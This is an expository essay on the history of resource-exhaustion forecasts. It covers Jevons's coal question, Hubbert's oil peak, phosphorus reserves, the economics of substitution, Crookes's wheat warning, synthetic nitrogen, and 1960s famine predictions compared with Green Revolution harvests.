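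Jevons was partly right about British coal, and Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) argues that he correctly foresaw its fate. Output began to fall within a century, deep British mines became expensive, and the United States overtook Britain as an industrial power. But he thought Britain could never replace its coal with imports, a trade he called "a commercial impossibility and absurdity". Replacing the supply of the 1860s would have taken about 1,200 ships the size of the Great Eastern, then the largest afloat. By 2006 Britain's net imports were about 50 million tonnes a year. More importantly, he expected expensive fuel to make the country poorer, but the British became far richer as they gave up coal.

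Estimates of a stock can also be too high, as they were for coal. A Royal Commission's 1871 estimate of Britain's supplies was six times too large, according to Rutledge's *Projections for Ultimate Coal Production from Production Histories Through 2012*. Early estimates for the Ruhr, Pennsylvania's anthracite fields and several other old mining regions were all more than twice what miners eventually produced. *Projections for Ultimate Coal Production from Production Histories* (Rutledge, 2009) found that Britain had already produced 99 percent of its apparent final total.

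That total does not measure how much coal there was, however, because miners left thin and deep seams that cost too much to work. Whether a seam is worth working depends on the price of oil, gas and foreign coal. Much of the coal that the commissioners had counted could be dug but never became profitable.

### Hubbert's curve

Output from a mine or oilfield usually falls before the deposit is empty, so M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, tried to predict when American oil output would start to fall. His method in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) rests on two facts about any fixed stock. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and on a graph of yearly production, the area under the whole curve equals the total amount extracted. If a forecaster knows past production and can estimate the total, only a limited range of curves will fit.

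Hubbert drew his first curves by hand. He later used Verhulst's logistic equation, replacing the population with all the oil produced so far and the maximum *K* with *U*, the total that people will ever produce. Yearly production then follows a symmetrical bell curve that peaks when half of *U* has been produced.

The United States had produced about 53 billion barrels of oil by the end of 1955 and was adding 2.4 billion a year. Hubbert estimated that total production would eventually reach 150 billion barrels. The halfway point, 75 billion, was then 22 billion barrels away, which would take eight or nine years at a slowly rising rate. With a total of 200 billion, the halfway point was 47 billion barrels away, which would take about 17 years. His own curves peaked in about 1965 and 1970. crash-watcher (2010), in *Refining peak oil rosy scenario part 2*, quotes his observation that the extra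 50 billion barrels equalled eight fields the size of East Texas, a very large American oilfield, but delayed the peak by only about five years.

American output did peak in 1970, which made Hubbert famous, but his success was partly luck. His preferred total of 150 billion barrels put the peak in 1965, and crash-watcher describes the higher total of 200 billion as almost an afterthought. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest* says instead that he thought 150 billion too low and added the other 50 billion arbitrarily. He also underestimated the height of the peak. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, he forecast 3 billion barrels for 1970, and the country produced 3.5 billion.

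Hubbert's rivals did much worse. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists their estimates of the American total, from about 400 billion to 1,000 billion barrels. The highest came from Vincent McKelvey of the USGS, who later became its director. With totals like these, Hubbert's method would have put the peak decades later. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* describes a conflict between the two men that lasted into the 1970s. For more than thirty years, production figures supported Hubbert. By 2008 output had fallen to 5 million barrels a day, about half the 1970 level.

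Then oil companies learned to get oil from shale, a rock so dense that oil hardly moves through it. They drill sideways along the layer and force in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock. American output passed its 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025. Output would have fallen to about 1.1 million barrels a day by then if it had followed a logistic curve with Hubbert's higher total, 200 billion barrels, and the peak he forecast for 1970. The country has now produced about 250 billion barrels, well over that total.

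Hubbert had defined his total as the oil "producible by methods now in use". His paper included the example of Illinois, where a new method had revived production. The state had an oil boom after 1905, followed by 25 years of decline, because geologists had found all the fields they could detect from the surface. In 1937 companies began to search with seismographs, which use shock waves to map buried rock, and by 1940 the state's output had reached a second, much higher peak. A single bell curve fitted to Illinois production in 1930 would have missed most of the state's oil. Hubbert still drew a single cycle for the whole country, although he expected a third one in Illinois.

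He thought nuclear power could replace fossil fuels for centuries, so he did not predict disaster either. This is also why nuclear energy comes first in his paper's title.

### Dates for a world oil peak

Warnings that oil would run out were already decades old in 1956. According to an article from the International Association for Energy Economics, the US Geological Survey warned in about 1910 that America was running out of oil. Around 1920, a professor in Michigan expected drivers to abandon their cars by the roadside for lack of fuel.

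Hubbert put the world's total at 1,250 billion barrels of oil and expected output to peak in about 2000, at 12.5 billion barrels a year. In 2000 the world produced about twice that, and output was still rising. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère wrote in *Scientific American* that people had used about 800 billion barrels of conventional oil and could recover only about 1,000 billion more. The halfway point was therefore a few years away, and they expected output to start falling before 2010. Kenneth Deffeyes, who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, predicted, not entirely seriously, that output would peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. World production of oil and similar liquids grew from about 85 million barrels a day in 2005 to about 106 million in 2025.

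Defenders of these forecasts reply that conventional oil did peak. Conventional oil flows through ordinary porous rock into a well, so the term excludes shale oil and Canada's tar sands. The International Energy Agency reported in 2018 that conventional crude output had peaked in 2008, at 69.5 million barrels a day, and had since fallen by about 2.5 million. Output in the United States, excluding shale, also peaked and is now roughly half of what it was in 1970.

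This is a fair defence of the geology. Campbell and Laherrère had said plainly that they meant conventional oil, and their date was close. But most people cared about the forecast because they feared a shortage of fuel, and petrol made from shale oil works just as well in a car. Brown was right about wild fish in the same limited way. The fall in conventional output also does not prove that the fields could produce no more, because exporting countries held some oil back when shale oil flooded the market.

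Shale may not last as long as the old fields did. A typical well loses more than half of its output in the first year or two, so companies have to keep drilling to maintain production. World oil production will eventually peak, but electric cars or limits on carbon emissions could cause the peak before geological limits do, much as gas displaced British coal before the coal ran out.

Forecasters have also applied Hubbert's method to the world's coal. According to World Pipelines, Tadeusz Patzek and Gregory Croft predicted in 2010 that production would peak in about 2011, but the world now mines more than 9 billion tonnes a year, well above the 2011 figure. In *Estimating long-term world coal production with logit and probit transforms*, Rutledge fitted S-curves to each region's past production and estimated that the world would eventually produce 680 billion tonnes in total. He later put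 production up to 2012 at 334 billion tonnes, almost half, so a single symmetrical curve with this total would have peaked in about 2013. Miners have since produced more than 100 billion tonnes, and at the present rate the total would pass 680 billion in the early 2050s. His curves may still prove right, but only if output starts to fall fairly soon.

### Phosphorus

No crop can grow without phosphorus, and farmers get most of what they add to their fields from phosphate rock. In 2009 Dana Cordell, Jan-Olof Drangert and Stuart White published "The story of phosphorus" in the journal *Global Environmental Change*. They took the phosphorus in the world's reserves, about 2.4 billion tonnes, and added the 0.9 billion that miners had already extracted. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve of extraction to this total, and it peaked in about 2033. The price of phosphate rock had just risen about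 eightfold in little more than a year, so the forecast attracted much attention.

In 2010 Steven Van Kauwenbergh of the International Fertilizer Development Center, an American research organisation, reviewed older geological reports on Morocco and concluded that its reserves were about nine times the official figure. The USGS largely accepted this in early 2011. It raised its estimate for Morocco and Western Sahara from 5.7 billion to 50 billion tonnes of phosphate rock, and its world estimate from 16 billion to 65 billion. The static lifetime rose from about 90 years to about 370, although nobody had found a major new deposit. Cordell and her colleagues recalculated the peak as falling between about 2050 and 2090.

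Joost Edixhoven and two colleagues argued in 2014 that much of the Moroccan rock in the new figure should be counted as resources rather than reserves, because nobody had shown that companies could mine it at a profit. If they are right, the 370-year lifetime is too long for the same reason that the Royal Commission's estimate for British coal was too high. About two thirds of the world's reserves are in Morocco and Western Sahara, so a war or an export ban there could leave importing countries short of fertiliser while centuries' worth remained in the ground.

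Unlike oil, phosphorus has no substitute, because plants cannot use another element in its place. But using phosphorus does not destroy it, and farmers can recover some from manure and sewage. The 2009 paper itself estimated that only about a fifth of the phosphorus mined for food production ends up in the food people eat. The rest stays in the soil, washes into rivers or is wasted along the way, so farmers and food companies could use much less phosphate rock before crops ran short of phosphorus.

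## Why the limiting factor changes: substitution and its limits

When the price of phosphate rock jumped in 2007 and 2008, many farmers bought less fertiliser and relied on what earlier applications had left in the soil. By the end of 2009 the price had fallen by about three quarters, partly because of the recession. Economists expect some response like this whenever a resource becomes scarce, which is the main reason most of them doubt forecasts of exhaustion.

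### What a higher price sets in motion

When buyers want more of a material than producers supply, its price rises, and it becomes profitable for companies to search for new deposits and extract from poorer ones. Scrap dealers collect more metal. Manufacturers use less of the material in each product or switch to another, and inventors stand to earn more from a replacement. In *Scarce or abundant?*, Neumayer (2000) calls the belief that these responses will suffice "the resource optimists' creed".

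Higher prices make poorer ores worth mining. Suppose it costs 60 dollars to dig up and process a tonne of rock, and copper sells for 10,000 dollars a tonne. The rock must contain at least 0.6 percent copper to cover its cost. If the price of copper doubles, 0.3 percent is enough, and a great deal of waste rock becomes ore.

These responses take very different lengths of time. A factory can cut its metal waste within weeks, but a new copper mine often takes more than fifteen years from discovery to first production, and nobody can schedule an invention. A shortage can therefore do real harm for a decade even if the high price eventually ends it.

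Prices can also rise before a shortage arrives. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling pointed out that a mine owner can sell a tonne of ore today and bank the profit, or sell it later. If owners expect the profit per tonne to grow faster than money in the bank, they will hold ore back, which raises today's price. Selling now and waiting are equally attractive only if the profit grows at the rate of interest. At 5 percent, a profit of 100 dollars a tonne this year should be 105 dollars next year. Neumayer stresses that this rule holds only under strict assumptions, including that owners know how much ore is left. New discoveries can push prices down for decades, and if nobody has to pay for using the resource, there is no price to rise and encourage substitution.

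### Why another limit comes next

In the earlier example of a grain field, nitrogen limited the harvest. If grain sells for 200 dollars a tonne and each tonne needs 25 kg of nitrogen, an extra kilogram of nitrogen is worth 8 dollars to the farmer, while extra water and phosphorus are worth nothing. Merchants and chemists who want to sell to the farmer will therefore work on supplying nitrogen. Once the field has 75 kg of nitrogen, water becomes the limit and more nitrogen is useless. Each tonne of grain needs 500 cubic metres of water, so an extra cubic metre is now worth 40 cents.

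People have the strongest reason to cut the cost of whichever input limits production now, so a correct analysis of today's limit can be a poor guide to the limit in thirty years. The next limit may, however, be harder to remove.

### Substitutes that trend data leave out

A forecaster who accepts all this still has to find the substitute in the figures, and it is often missing.

- Nobody has invented it yet. Jevons could not have included solar panels in an account of British energy in 1865.
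- It is too small to notice. Shale oil hardly registered in American production figures in 2005.
- It is inside the total. Brown's 100 million tonnes of fish included the farmed fish that would later supply most of the growth.
- Statisticians file it under another heading. Glass fibre replaced copper in long-distance telephone cables, but a copper forecast has no column for glass.
- People stop wanting the original product. Digital cameras ended most of the demand for silver in photographic film, although nobody had found a better source of silver.

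Forecasters could have found farmed fish and glass fibre by looking at more tables. Solar panels weren't in any table, so forecasters could only have allowed for them by widening their range of dates.

### Crookes and the wheat shortage of 1931

In his *Address of the President before the British Association*, given in Bristol in September 1898, the chemist William Crookes said that England and all civilised nations stood "in deadly peril of not having enough to eat". He counted 516.5 million people who lived on wheat bread, nearly 40 percent more than in 1871, and expected about 746 million by 1931. Wheat use, including seed, was 4.5 bushels per person a year.

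| | Million acres | Bushels per acre | Million bushels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat harvest in 1898 | 163 | 12.7 | 2,070 |
| With all the land that farmers could add | 263 | 12.7 | 3,340 |
| With the area of 1898 and more fertiliser | 163 | 20 | 3,260 |

The second row would feed the bread-eaters only until 1931. Crookes preferred the third. He thought wheat soils generally lacked only nitrogen, which makes up nearly four fifths of the air but is useless to wheat as a gas. Chemists call nitrogen fixed when it is part of a compound that plants can absorb, such as the nitrate mined in Chile's northern desert. In trials at Rothamsted in England, a field without manure averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years. With 560 pounds of nitrate an acre and some other minerals, it averaged 36.4 bushels over the next thirteen. Each extra bushel therefore took about 23 pounds of nitrate.

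At that rate, raising the world's yield to 20 bushels would take another 12 million tons of nitrate a year, ten times Chile's exports. Crookes thought Chile might have 50 million tons left, including material too poor to use at the time, and this would last about four years.

His remedy was to make nitrate from air. In 1892 he had shown that a strong electric current makes air burn and form nitric acid, which a factory could turn into nitrate. He estimated that with power from Niagara Falls this nitrate would cost no more than £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate. He asked whether he was "simply shifting difficulties a little further back" by replacing a shortage of nitrate with a shortage of electricity, but concluded, wrongly, that Niagara alone could supply the power. By his own figures a ton of nitrate took 14,000 kilowatt-hours, so 12 million tons a year would need about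 19 million kilowatts running day and night, about four times the capacity of all the power stations on the Niagara River today.

Crookes had also considered and rejected other solutions. He argued that the United States had practically no unploughed prairie left for wheat, and that people exaggerated how much Canada and Argentina could grow. Gasworks produced too little ammonia, and growing clover too often made land barren. He also ruled out switching to maize or rye because "we are born wheat-eaters". By "we" he meant white people, whose muscles and brains he thought needed wheat.

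### What happened by 1931

There was a glut of wheat in 1931. Stocks were at a record high, and wheat had never been so cheap relative to other goods, according to *The World Wheat Situation, 1930-31* (1931), a Stanford University review. Russell observed in *Machine Age Spoils a Prophecy* that wheat had indeed brought "dire distress", but because there was too much of it.

Some scientists thought chemistry had prevented the wheat shortage Crookes forecast. *Debt to Science*, a newspaper report from 1930, quotes the botanist F. O. Bower, who held Crookes's old post that year and gave the credit mainly to synthetic nitrogen and better strains of wheat. The yields do not support him on nitrogen. In *Trends of Yield in Major Wheat Regions Since 1885*, Bennett (1938) calculated nine-year average yields for most of the world outside Russia and China. They stayed between 13.4 and 14.9 bushels an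 acre, short of Crookes's 20.

The extra wheat came from extra land. By 1930 farmers were growing roughly 250 million acres of wheat outside Russia and about 80 million in it, far more than the 263 million Crookes had thought possible. Bennett lists the regions where the wheat area at least doubled between 1890 and 1930, and two of them are on the American plains, where Crookes had seen no room for more. On Canada's prairies the wheat area grew from little more than a million acres to over 20 million. Bower was right about breeding, because better varieties and machinery helped to keep average yields steady while farmers moved onto drier land. Fertiliser did raise yields in Australia, but it was mostly phosphate, whereas Crookes had assumed that soils lacked only nitrogen.

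Even so, Crookes had given a conditional warning, which is harder to judge than a flat prediction. A writer in The Spectator noticed in 1898 that he first scared his audience and then calmed it. A warning that famine will come unless yields rise is wrong only if yields stay low and there is still no famine. Often people act on such a warning, so nobody learns whether it was sound. But yields stayed nearly as low as Crookes had feared, yet there was a surplus of wheat, so even his conditional warning was wrong. His date of 1931 was also sensitive to small changes in yield. By his own figures, another 1.3 bushels an acre on all 263 million acres would have postponed the shortage by about ten years.

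John Lawes and Henry Gilbert, who had run the Rothamsted trials, did not share Crookes's alarm, according to *Science and Food Supply* (1930), an article in *Nature*. But his warning was more useful than a prediction alone, because he told chemists which problem to solve and what price they had to beat.

### Synthetic nitrogen and the limits that followed

Norwegian factories began to make nitrate with electric arcs in 1905, much as Crookes had proposed. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a better method, which makes ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high pressure over an iron catalyst. Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process, and the first factory opened in 1913. The Haber–Bosch process needs much less energy than the arc, so the error about Niagara did not matter.

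Haber later said he had wanted to meet the growing demand for food. Erisman et al. (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, add that explosives were also a central motive, and that ammonia kept Germany supplied with them when the Allies cut off Chilean nitrate in the First World War. Most of the growth in fertiliser came after 1950. Erisman et al. estimate that synthetic nitrogen fed 44 percent of the world's people in 2000 and 48 percent in 2008.

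These figures depend on a guess that, without synthetic nitrogen, other improvements would have raised productivity by 20 percent between 1950 and 2000. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) applies the 48 percent to every later year, which gives about 3.9 billion people in 2023. A separate study by Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli put the number at 3.8 billion in 2019. So "about half" is a fair summary, but half the world would not necessarily starve without synthetic nitrogen, because people would eat less meat and farmers would waste less fertiliser. In 2005 farmers used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, while the food people ate contained 17 million. Still, Smil (1999) is probably right that the population could not have grown from 1.6 billion to six billion in the twentieth century without Haber–Bosch.

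Much of the lost nitrogen ends up in rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algal blooms, and some becomes a greenhouse gas. The supply of nitrogen fertiliser also depends on natural gas, the usual source of the hydrogen used to make it. In Rural 21, Gabrielli and Rosa calculate that 1.07 billion people eat food grown with imported fertiliser, and that another 710 million depend on fertiliser that their own countries make from imported gas.

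The danger of this became clear in 2026, when war closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf states ship their fertiliser. Prices of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, reached their highest level since 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. In September, IFPRI, a food policy institute, described world prices and supplies as mixed in *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026). A month later, a United Nations official warned of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless the United States and Iran agreed within weeks on a plan to let fertiliser through, as Wongcha-um and Ghoshal (2026) report in *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*. Crookes had worried about running out of nitrate, but the world now has plenty of nitrogen and the problem is shipping it.

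### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*aK*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *a*)*R*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

*Y* is output, *R* is the resource, *K* is the other input (machines, for example), and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution is σ. If the resource becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines, firms use about σ percent less of it relative to machines. The formula is undefined at σ = 1 because it would require division by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, *Y* = *K*^*a* × *R*^(1 − *a*). As σ approaches zero it becomes Liebig's law of the minimum.

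Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, so output is also 1, and the supply of the resource then shrinks.

| Elasticity | Output with 90% of the resource | Output with 1% of the resource | Machines needed to restore output with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.30 | 3.6 times as many |
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.10 | 100 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.02 | no number is enough |

In the first row, σ = 2 makes the inner exponent one half. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, the average of 1 and 0.1 is 0.55, and the square of 0.55 is 0.30. Equal weights exaggerate the danger, because most resources account for a small part of costs. If the resource has a weight of 5 percent, cutting its quantity to 1 percent of the original leaves output at 0.91, 0.79 and 0.17 in the three rows.

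In 1974 Robert Solow, and separately Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, asked whether an economy that depends on a finite resource must decline. It need not if the elasticity of substitution between machines and the resource is above 1, because output can then continue after the resource is gone. Neumayer rejects this case as physically impossible, since nobody can make goods out of nothing. With an elasticity below 1, each tonne of the resource can yield only a limited amount of output, however many machines are used. Total output from a finite stock is then also finite, so without technical progress output must fall towards zero.

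When the elasticity is exactly 1, whether a limited stock of a resource can sustain constant output for ever depends on the exponents on machines and the resource. Suppose people save the same amount every year, so that the number of machines grows from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on, and the exponent on machines is three times the exponent on the resource. Resource use can then fall with the cube of the number of machines, to 1/8, 1/27 and 1/64 of the first year's use, without reducing output. Use never reaches zero, but the total never exceeds about 1.2 times the first year's use, so a stock of that size lasts for ever. If the two exponents are equal, use falls only to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the total grows without limit until it exhausts any stock.

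Consumption can therefore last if machines matter more in production than the resource does. Solow thought this condition was easily met, since capital's share of income was perhaps four times that of natural resources. But the example assumes that machines never wear out. If a tenth of them wear out each year, a growing stock needs more and more replacements, which eventually take up all of a constant output. Steady technical progress could solve this, and even make up for an elasticity below 1, but it would have to continue forever.

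### The cost of extraction

In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse looked for evidence of scarcity. If Americans were using up their best land and ore, each bushel of grain and ton of metal should have taken more and more labour and capital to produce. Instead, between 1870 and 1957, the labour and capital needed per unit fell by about half for farm products and by roughly three quarters for minerals. Only timber came to need more. Neumayer reports that two later studies extended the figures into the 1970s and again found declines.

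This is strong evidence against the idea that growth had already run into rising costs, as Jevons had expected for coal, but weaker evidence about how much was left. Neumayer cites whales and American timber, which became cheaper to harvest in the nineteenth century while they were disappearing, because whalers and loggers had better equipment. Barnett and Morse also counted only labour and capital, so a mine that replaced fifty men with a diesel shovel would have looked more efficient even if it used far more energy.

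### Complements, energy and the services of nature

Barnett and Morse concluded that "nature imposes particular scarcities, not an inescapable general scarcity". In *The Limits to Substitution* (1989), the biologist Paul Ehrlich replied that they had the physics backwards. He argued that matter is useful because it is not all alike, so a fine goblet is a different resource from a heap of broken glass. He accepted that plastics and computers had been successful substitutes. His main concern was the free services that ecosystems provide, such as making soil, pollinating crops and regulating the climate, which he thought would be "infinitely costly to replace".

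An experiment in Arizona suggests Ehrlich was partly right. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a glasshouse of just over a hectare that cost about 200 million dollars to build. Within 16 months oxygen had fallen from 21 percent of the air to about 14, and the managers had to pump more in. All the pollinating insects died out. But Ehrlich's "infinitely" applies to losing a service completely. Farmers who lose some of their wild bees can rent hives, and a town that loses a wood upstream can build a flood wall, though these substitutes usually cost more and work less well.

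The economist Herman Daly objected that machines and resources are mostly complements, each of little use without the other. He argued that the number of boats once limited the catch of fish, but now the number of fish does, and more boats will not increase the catch. He was right about wild fish, but people who wanted fish to eat bought farmed ones instead. How easily a resource can be replaced therefore depends on what counts as the output. Substitution is hardest if the output is wild cod, easier if it is any fish, and easier still if it is any protein. Neumayer adds that machines are made of resources, so building more machines to save a resource uses some of it up.

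Energy is the hardest input to replace because every process needs some. Early ammonia factories used more than 100 gigajoules per tonne, and the best ones now use less than 30. With natural gas as the raw material, chemistry sets a minimum of about 20. Engineers could therefore save a great deal at first but have little left to save, so the elasticity of substitution falls as a process nears its physical limit.

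Energy sources can replace each other much more easily. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Economists call a resource a backstop if its supply is practically unlimited at a steady cost. In 2000, Neumayer could not tell whether solar power would ever be cheap enough to be one. Solar panels have since become more than 90 percent cheaper. If energy is cheap enough, miners can also work much poorer ores.

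### What the estimates show

Economists have tried to measure the elasticity, with contradictory results. Neumayer lists ten studies of energy and capital published between 1974 and 1994. They use a slightly different measure, in which a negative number means that the two inputs are complements, and their results range from −3.8 to 2.26. Part of the disagreement may come from timing, since a factory owner with an old furnace has to pay for the fuel it burns now but can buy a better furnace in twenty years.

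Newer work supports this explanation. In 2021 John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson estimated that the elasticity of substitution between fossil energy and labour and capital combined is close to zero in the United States from one year to the next. Over decades it is much higher, because energy-saving invention increased sharply when oil became expensive in the 1970s. Chris Papageorgiou, Marianne Saam and Patrick Schulte (2017) found an elasticity of about 2 between clean and dirty energy in electricity generation, and nearly 3 in other industries.

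The evidence for nature is more indirect. Moritz Drupp and colleagues collected hundreds of surveys of what people would pay to protect it, and found that the amount rises by about 0.8 percent when income rises by 1 percent. On the usual assumptions, this implies an elasticity of substitution of about 1.3 between nature and ordinary goods. But this estimate reflects how people value nature, and crops may depend on pollinators more than survey respondents realise.

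Almost all such estimates come from economies in which the resource was still plentiful. In the table above, the three elasticities give practically the same output when the supply falls by a tenth, but the outputs differ fifteenfold when only 1 percent is left. Even cuts of a tenth have been rare, because the world has used more energy and more of most metals in almost every decade since 1900. That record is a good reason to expect that people will cope with moderate scarcity of something they buy and sell, and that forecasts which leave out substitution will tend to be too gloomy, but it can't be used to estimate the elasticity when only 1 percent of the supply is left.

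## Famine forecasts: grain yields and falling birth rates

In the mid-1960s several American writers thought food was already so scarce that higher prices and new inputs could not prevent a disaster. The Indian monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India in one year. Two popular books soon predicted that mass famine would come in the 1970s whatever anyone did.

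### The Paddocks and food triage

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a former diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. In their main image, population growth is a locomotive, stagnant food production is a mudslide across the track, and "collision is inevitable" (quoted in McPherson, *Action to Avert the Population-Food Crisis*, 1969). The brothers argued that poor countries had too little time to raise their harvests and that the United States would soon be unable to make up the difference.

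The Paddocks therefore proposed triage for food aid. Army doctors with too many casualties sort them into those who will die anyway, those who will live without help and those whom treatment can save, and treat only the last group. The Paddocks sorted countries the same way. They would have abandoned India, Egypt and Haiti, left Libya and Gambia to manage alone, and fed Pakistan and Tunisia, according to World Socialism's *Threat of Famine*, an October 1968 review. They wrote that sending food to the hopeless countries was "to throw sand in the ocean".

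In *On the Survival of People and Nations*, Partridge (1980) objected that a country is not like a wounded soldier, who either lives or dies. In a famine only some people starve, and a new government can change a country's prospects within a few years. The Paddocks' choices illustrate this. Pakistan broke apart in 1971, and its eastern half, now Bangladesh, had a severe famine three years later. India is now the world's largest exporter of rice.

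By January 1970 William Paddock no longer gave a date for the famines he predicted. "The famines will come sooner or later," he told a Milwaukee audience, according to The Milwaukee Journal's *World Faces Big Famine, Expert Says* (1970). He said that the populations of Africa and Latin America were doubling every 26 years, and that the world could not double its farm output in that time. He was right about grain, as the world's harvest grew by only about three quarters between 1970 and 1996. But world population grew by about 60 percent, so there was more grain per person.

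### Ehrlich's predictions and scenarios

Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who later wrote about the limits to substitution, was more widely read than the Paddocks. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne, he made several predictions without conditions:

- In the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", in spite of any emergency programmes.
- Nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.
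- There would be large famines within a decade or so, though their exact scale was hard to guess.

The book also contains three scenarios, which Ehrlich called "just possibilities, not predictions". The first two end in nuclear war. In the third, which he introduced as cheerful, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, perhaps half a billion people starve, and rich countries start to rebuild the poor ones in 1985. Counting their details as failed forecasts would be unfair, but Ehrlich did say that disasters of these kinds would occur. He also challenged readers to invent a more optimistic scenario than the third, so he evidently thought half a billion deaths was close to the best outcome anyone could hope for.

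Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine in India rested partly on the views of two experts. Raymond Ewell doubted that the country could feed another 200 million people by 1980, though he thought it might by 1990 or 2000. Louis Bean had studied 18 years of Indian harvests and thought the 1967–68 crop, about 95 million tonnes, was at a maximum. He gave odds of two to one that harvests in the next two or three years would be between 88 and 96 million tonnes. The next three harvests were 94, 99.5 and 108 million tonnes. By 1980 India had roughly 180 million more people than in 1967 and harvested 130 million tonnes, so it had slightly more grain per person.

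### Food supply and famine deaths after 1968

The table compares the world around 1968 with the latest figures.

| | Late 1960s | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.6 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Food supply per person per day | about 2,400 kcal | about 3,000 kcal |
| The same for India | about 2,100 kcal | about 2,600 kcal |
| Undernourished people | about 900 million | about 670 million |
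| Births per thousand people a year | 34 | 16 |
| Deaths per thousand people a year | 13 | 8 |

Food supply has grown faster than population on every continent over the past 60 years (Genetic Literacy Project, *The battle to feed humanity is over*, 2026). About one person in three in developing countries was undernourished around 1970, compared with about one in twelve worldwide now. These undernourishment figures are less certain, because FAO has changed its method several times and the earlier one covers only developing countries.

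Famines killed more than 10 million people in the 1960s, most of them in China before 1963. They killed about three million in the 1970s, mostly in Cambodia, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Since then they have killed one to two million people per decade, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, although more than a million died between 2020 and 2023 alone.

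Estimates of famine deaths in the 1970s are poor. World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) warns that researchers counted deaths in African famines of that period with methods often no better than those of a century earlier. Our World in Data's *Famines and the deaths in them* (2025) explains that the dataset also leaves out famines that killed fewer than 100,000 people. But even if the true toll was three times the estimate, it was about nine million. The forecast of "hundreds of millions" of deaths means at least 200 million, more than twenty times as many.

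New famines have become only a little less frequent, falling from about five per decade before 1950 to about four afterwards, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*. Many had little to do with the total food supply. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years around it. Floods had put farm labourers out of work, and they could not afford rice once its price rose. Dividing the harvest by the population, as Ehrlich and the Paddocks did, would not have predicted this famine.

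For a few years the forecasts seemed to be coming true. Bad harvests in 1972 and huge Soviet grain purchases helped triple the price of wheat. Time reported famine in Ethiopia and across the Sahel, and warned that one poor harvest could bring massive hunger to India. Harvests recovered later in the decade.

Ehrlich later argued that he had been broadly right. Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism* quotes a letter in which he said that 200 million or more people had starved since 1968, including children who were weakened by hunger and died of disease. That is about 5.5 million a year over almost four decades. In 1968 he had put deaths from hunger at 3.5 million a year at least, and called that "a mere handful" compared with what was coming. World population had nearly doubled by the time of the letter, so even by his own figures there was little increase in the death rate from hunger. Fewer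 than five million children under five now die each year from all causes.

### Short-stemmed wheat and rice

Traditional wheat is tall, and if a farmer gives it a lot of nitrogen, the ears grow so heavy that the stalks fall over before harvest. The stalk therefore limited many farmers' yields, and more fertilizer alone would not have helped much.

Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder who worked in Mexico, crossed disease-resistant wheats with plants descended from a short Japanese variety. The new wheat stood up under heavy ears and put about half of its above-ground growth into grain, compared with about a third in older varieties. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines bred short rice in the same way and released its first famous variety, IR8, in 1966. IR8 also ripened several weeks sooner, so farmers with enough water could grow a second crop in the same year.

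The new seeds needed synthetic nitrogen and reliable water to raise yields much. McPherson noted that without extra fertilizer, the "miracle" rice yielded hardly more than ordinary rice. Indian governments therefore subsidised fertilizer, and farmers drilled millions of wells. The combination of new seeds, fertilizer and irrigation became known as the Green Revolution.

| Crop year | Wheat (tonnes per hectare) | Rice (tonnes per hectare) | All food grains (million tonnes) |
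|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 89 |
| 1967–68 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 95 |
| 1970–71 | 1.31 | 1.12 | 108 |
| 1980–81 | 1.63 | 1.34 | 130 |
| 1990–91 | 2.28 | 1.74 | 176 |
| 2023–24 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 332 |

India's grain harvest has nearly quadrupled since 1964–65 on only about a tenth more land.

Some of this was already visible when Ehrlich finished writing in April 1968. Indian farmers were harvesting 16.5 million tonnes of wheat, a third more than their previous record, and an American aid official had coined the phrase "green revolution" a month earlier. Ehrlich knew about the new grains and thought they were the most promising of the current programmes. He quoted an estimate by Lester Brown, then an American agricultural official, that farmers had planted 16 million acres of them. But he thought good weather explained most of the recovery, and he worried that pests would spread through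 fields of identical plants.

Those doubts were reasonable after a single good year, but a harvest trend could not justify his certainty about famine. Short-stemmed wheat, like fish farming in 1989, was a substitute that had not been measured. In 1967–68 it covered about 3 million hectares in India, or one fortieth of the land under grain, so it hardly affected the totals that Bean had studied.

Other writers with the same information were less sure. Orville Freeman, the American agriculture secretary, thought the world could avoid famine if it brought food and population into balance within fifteen to twenty years. McPherson expected the new grains only to give the world more time.

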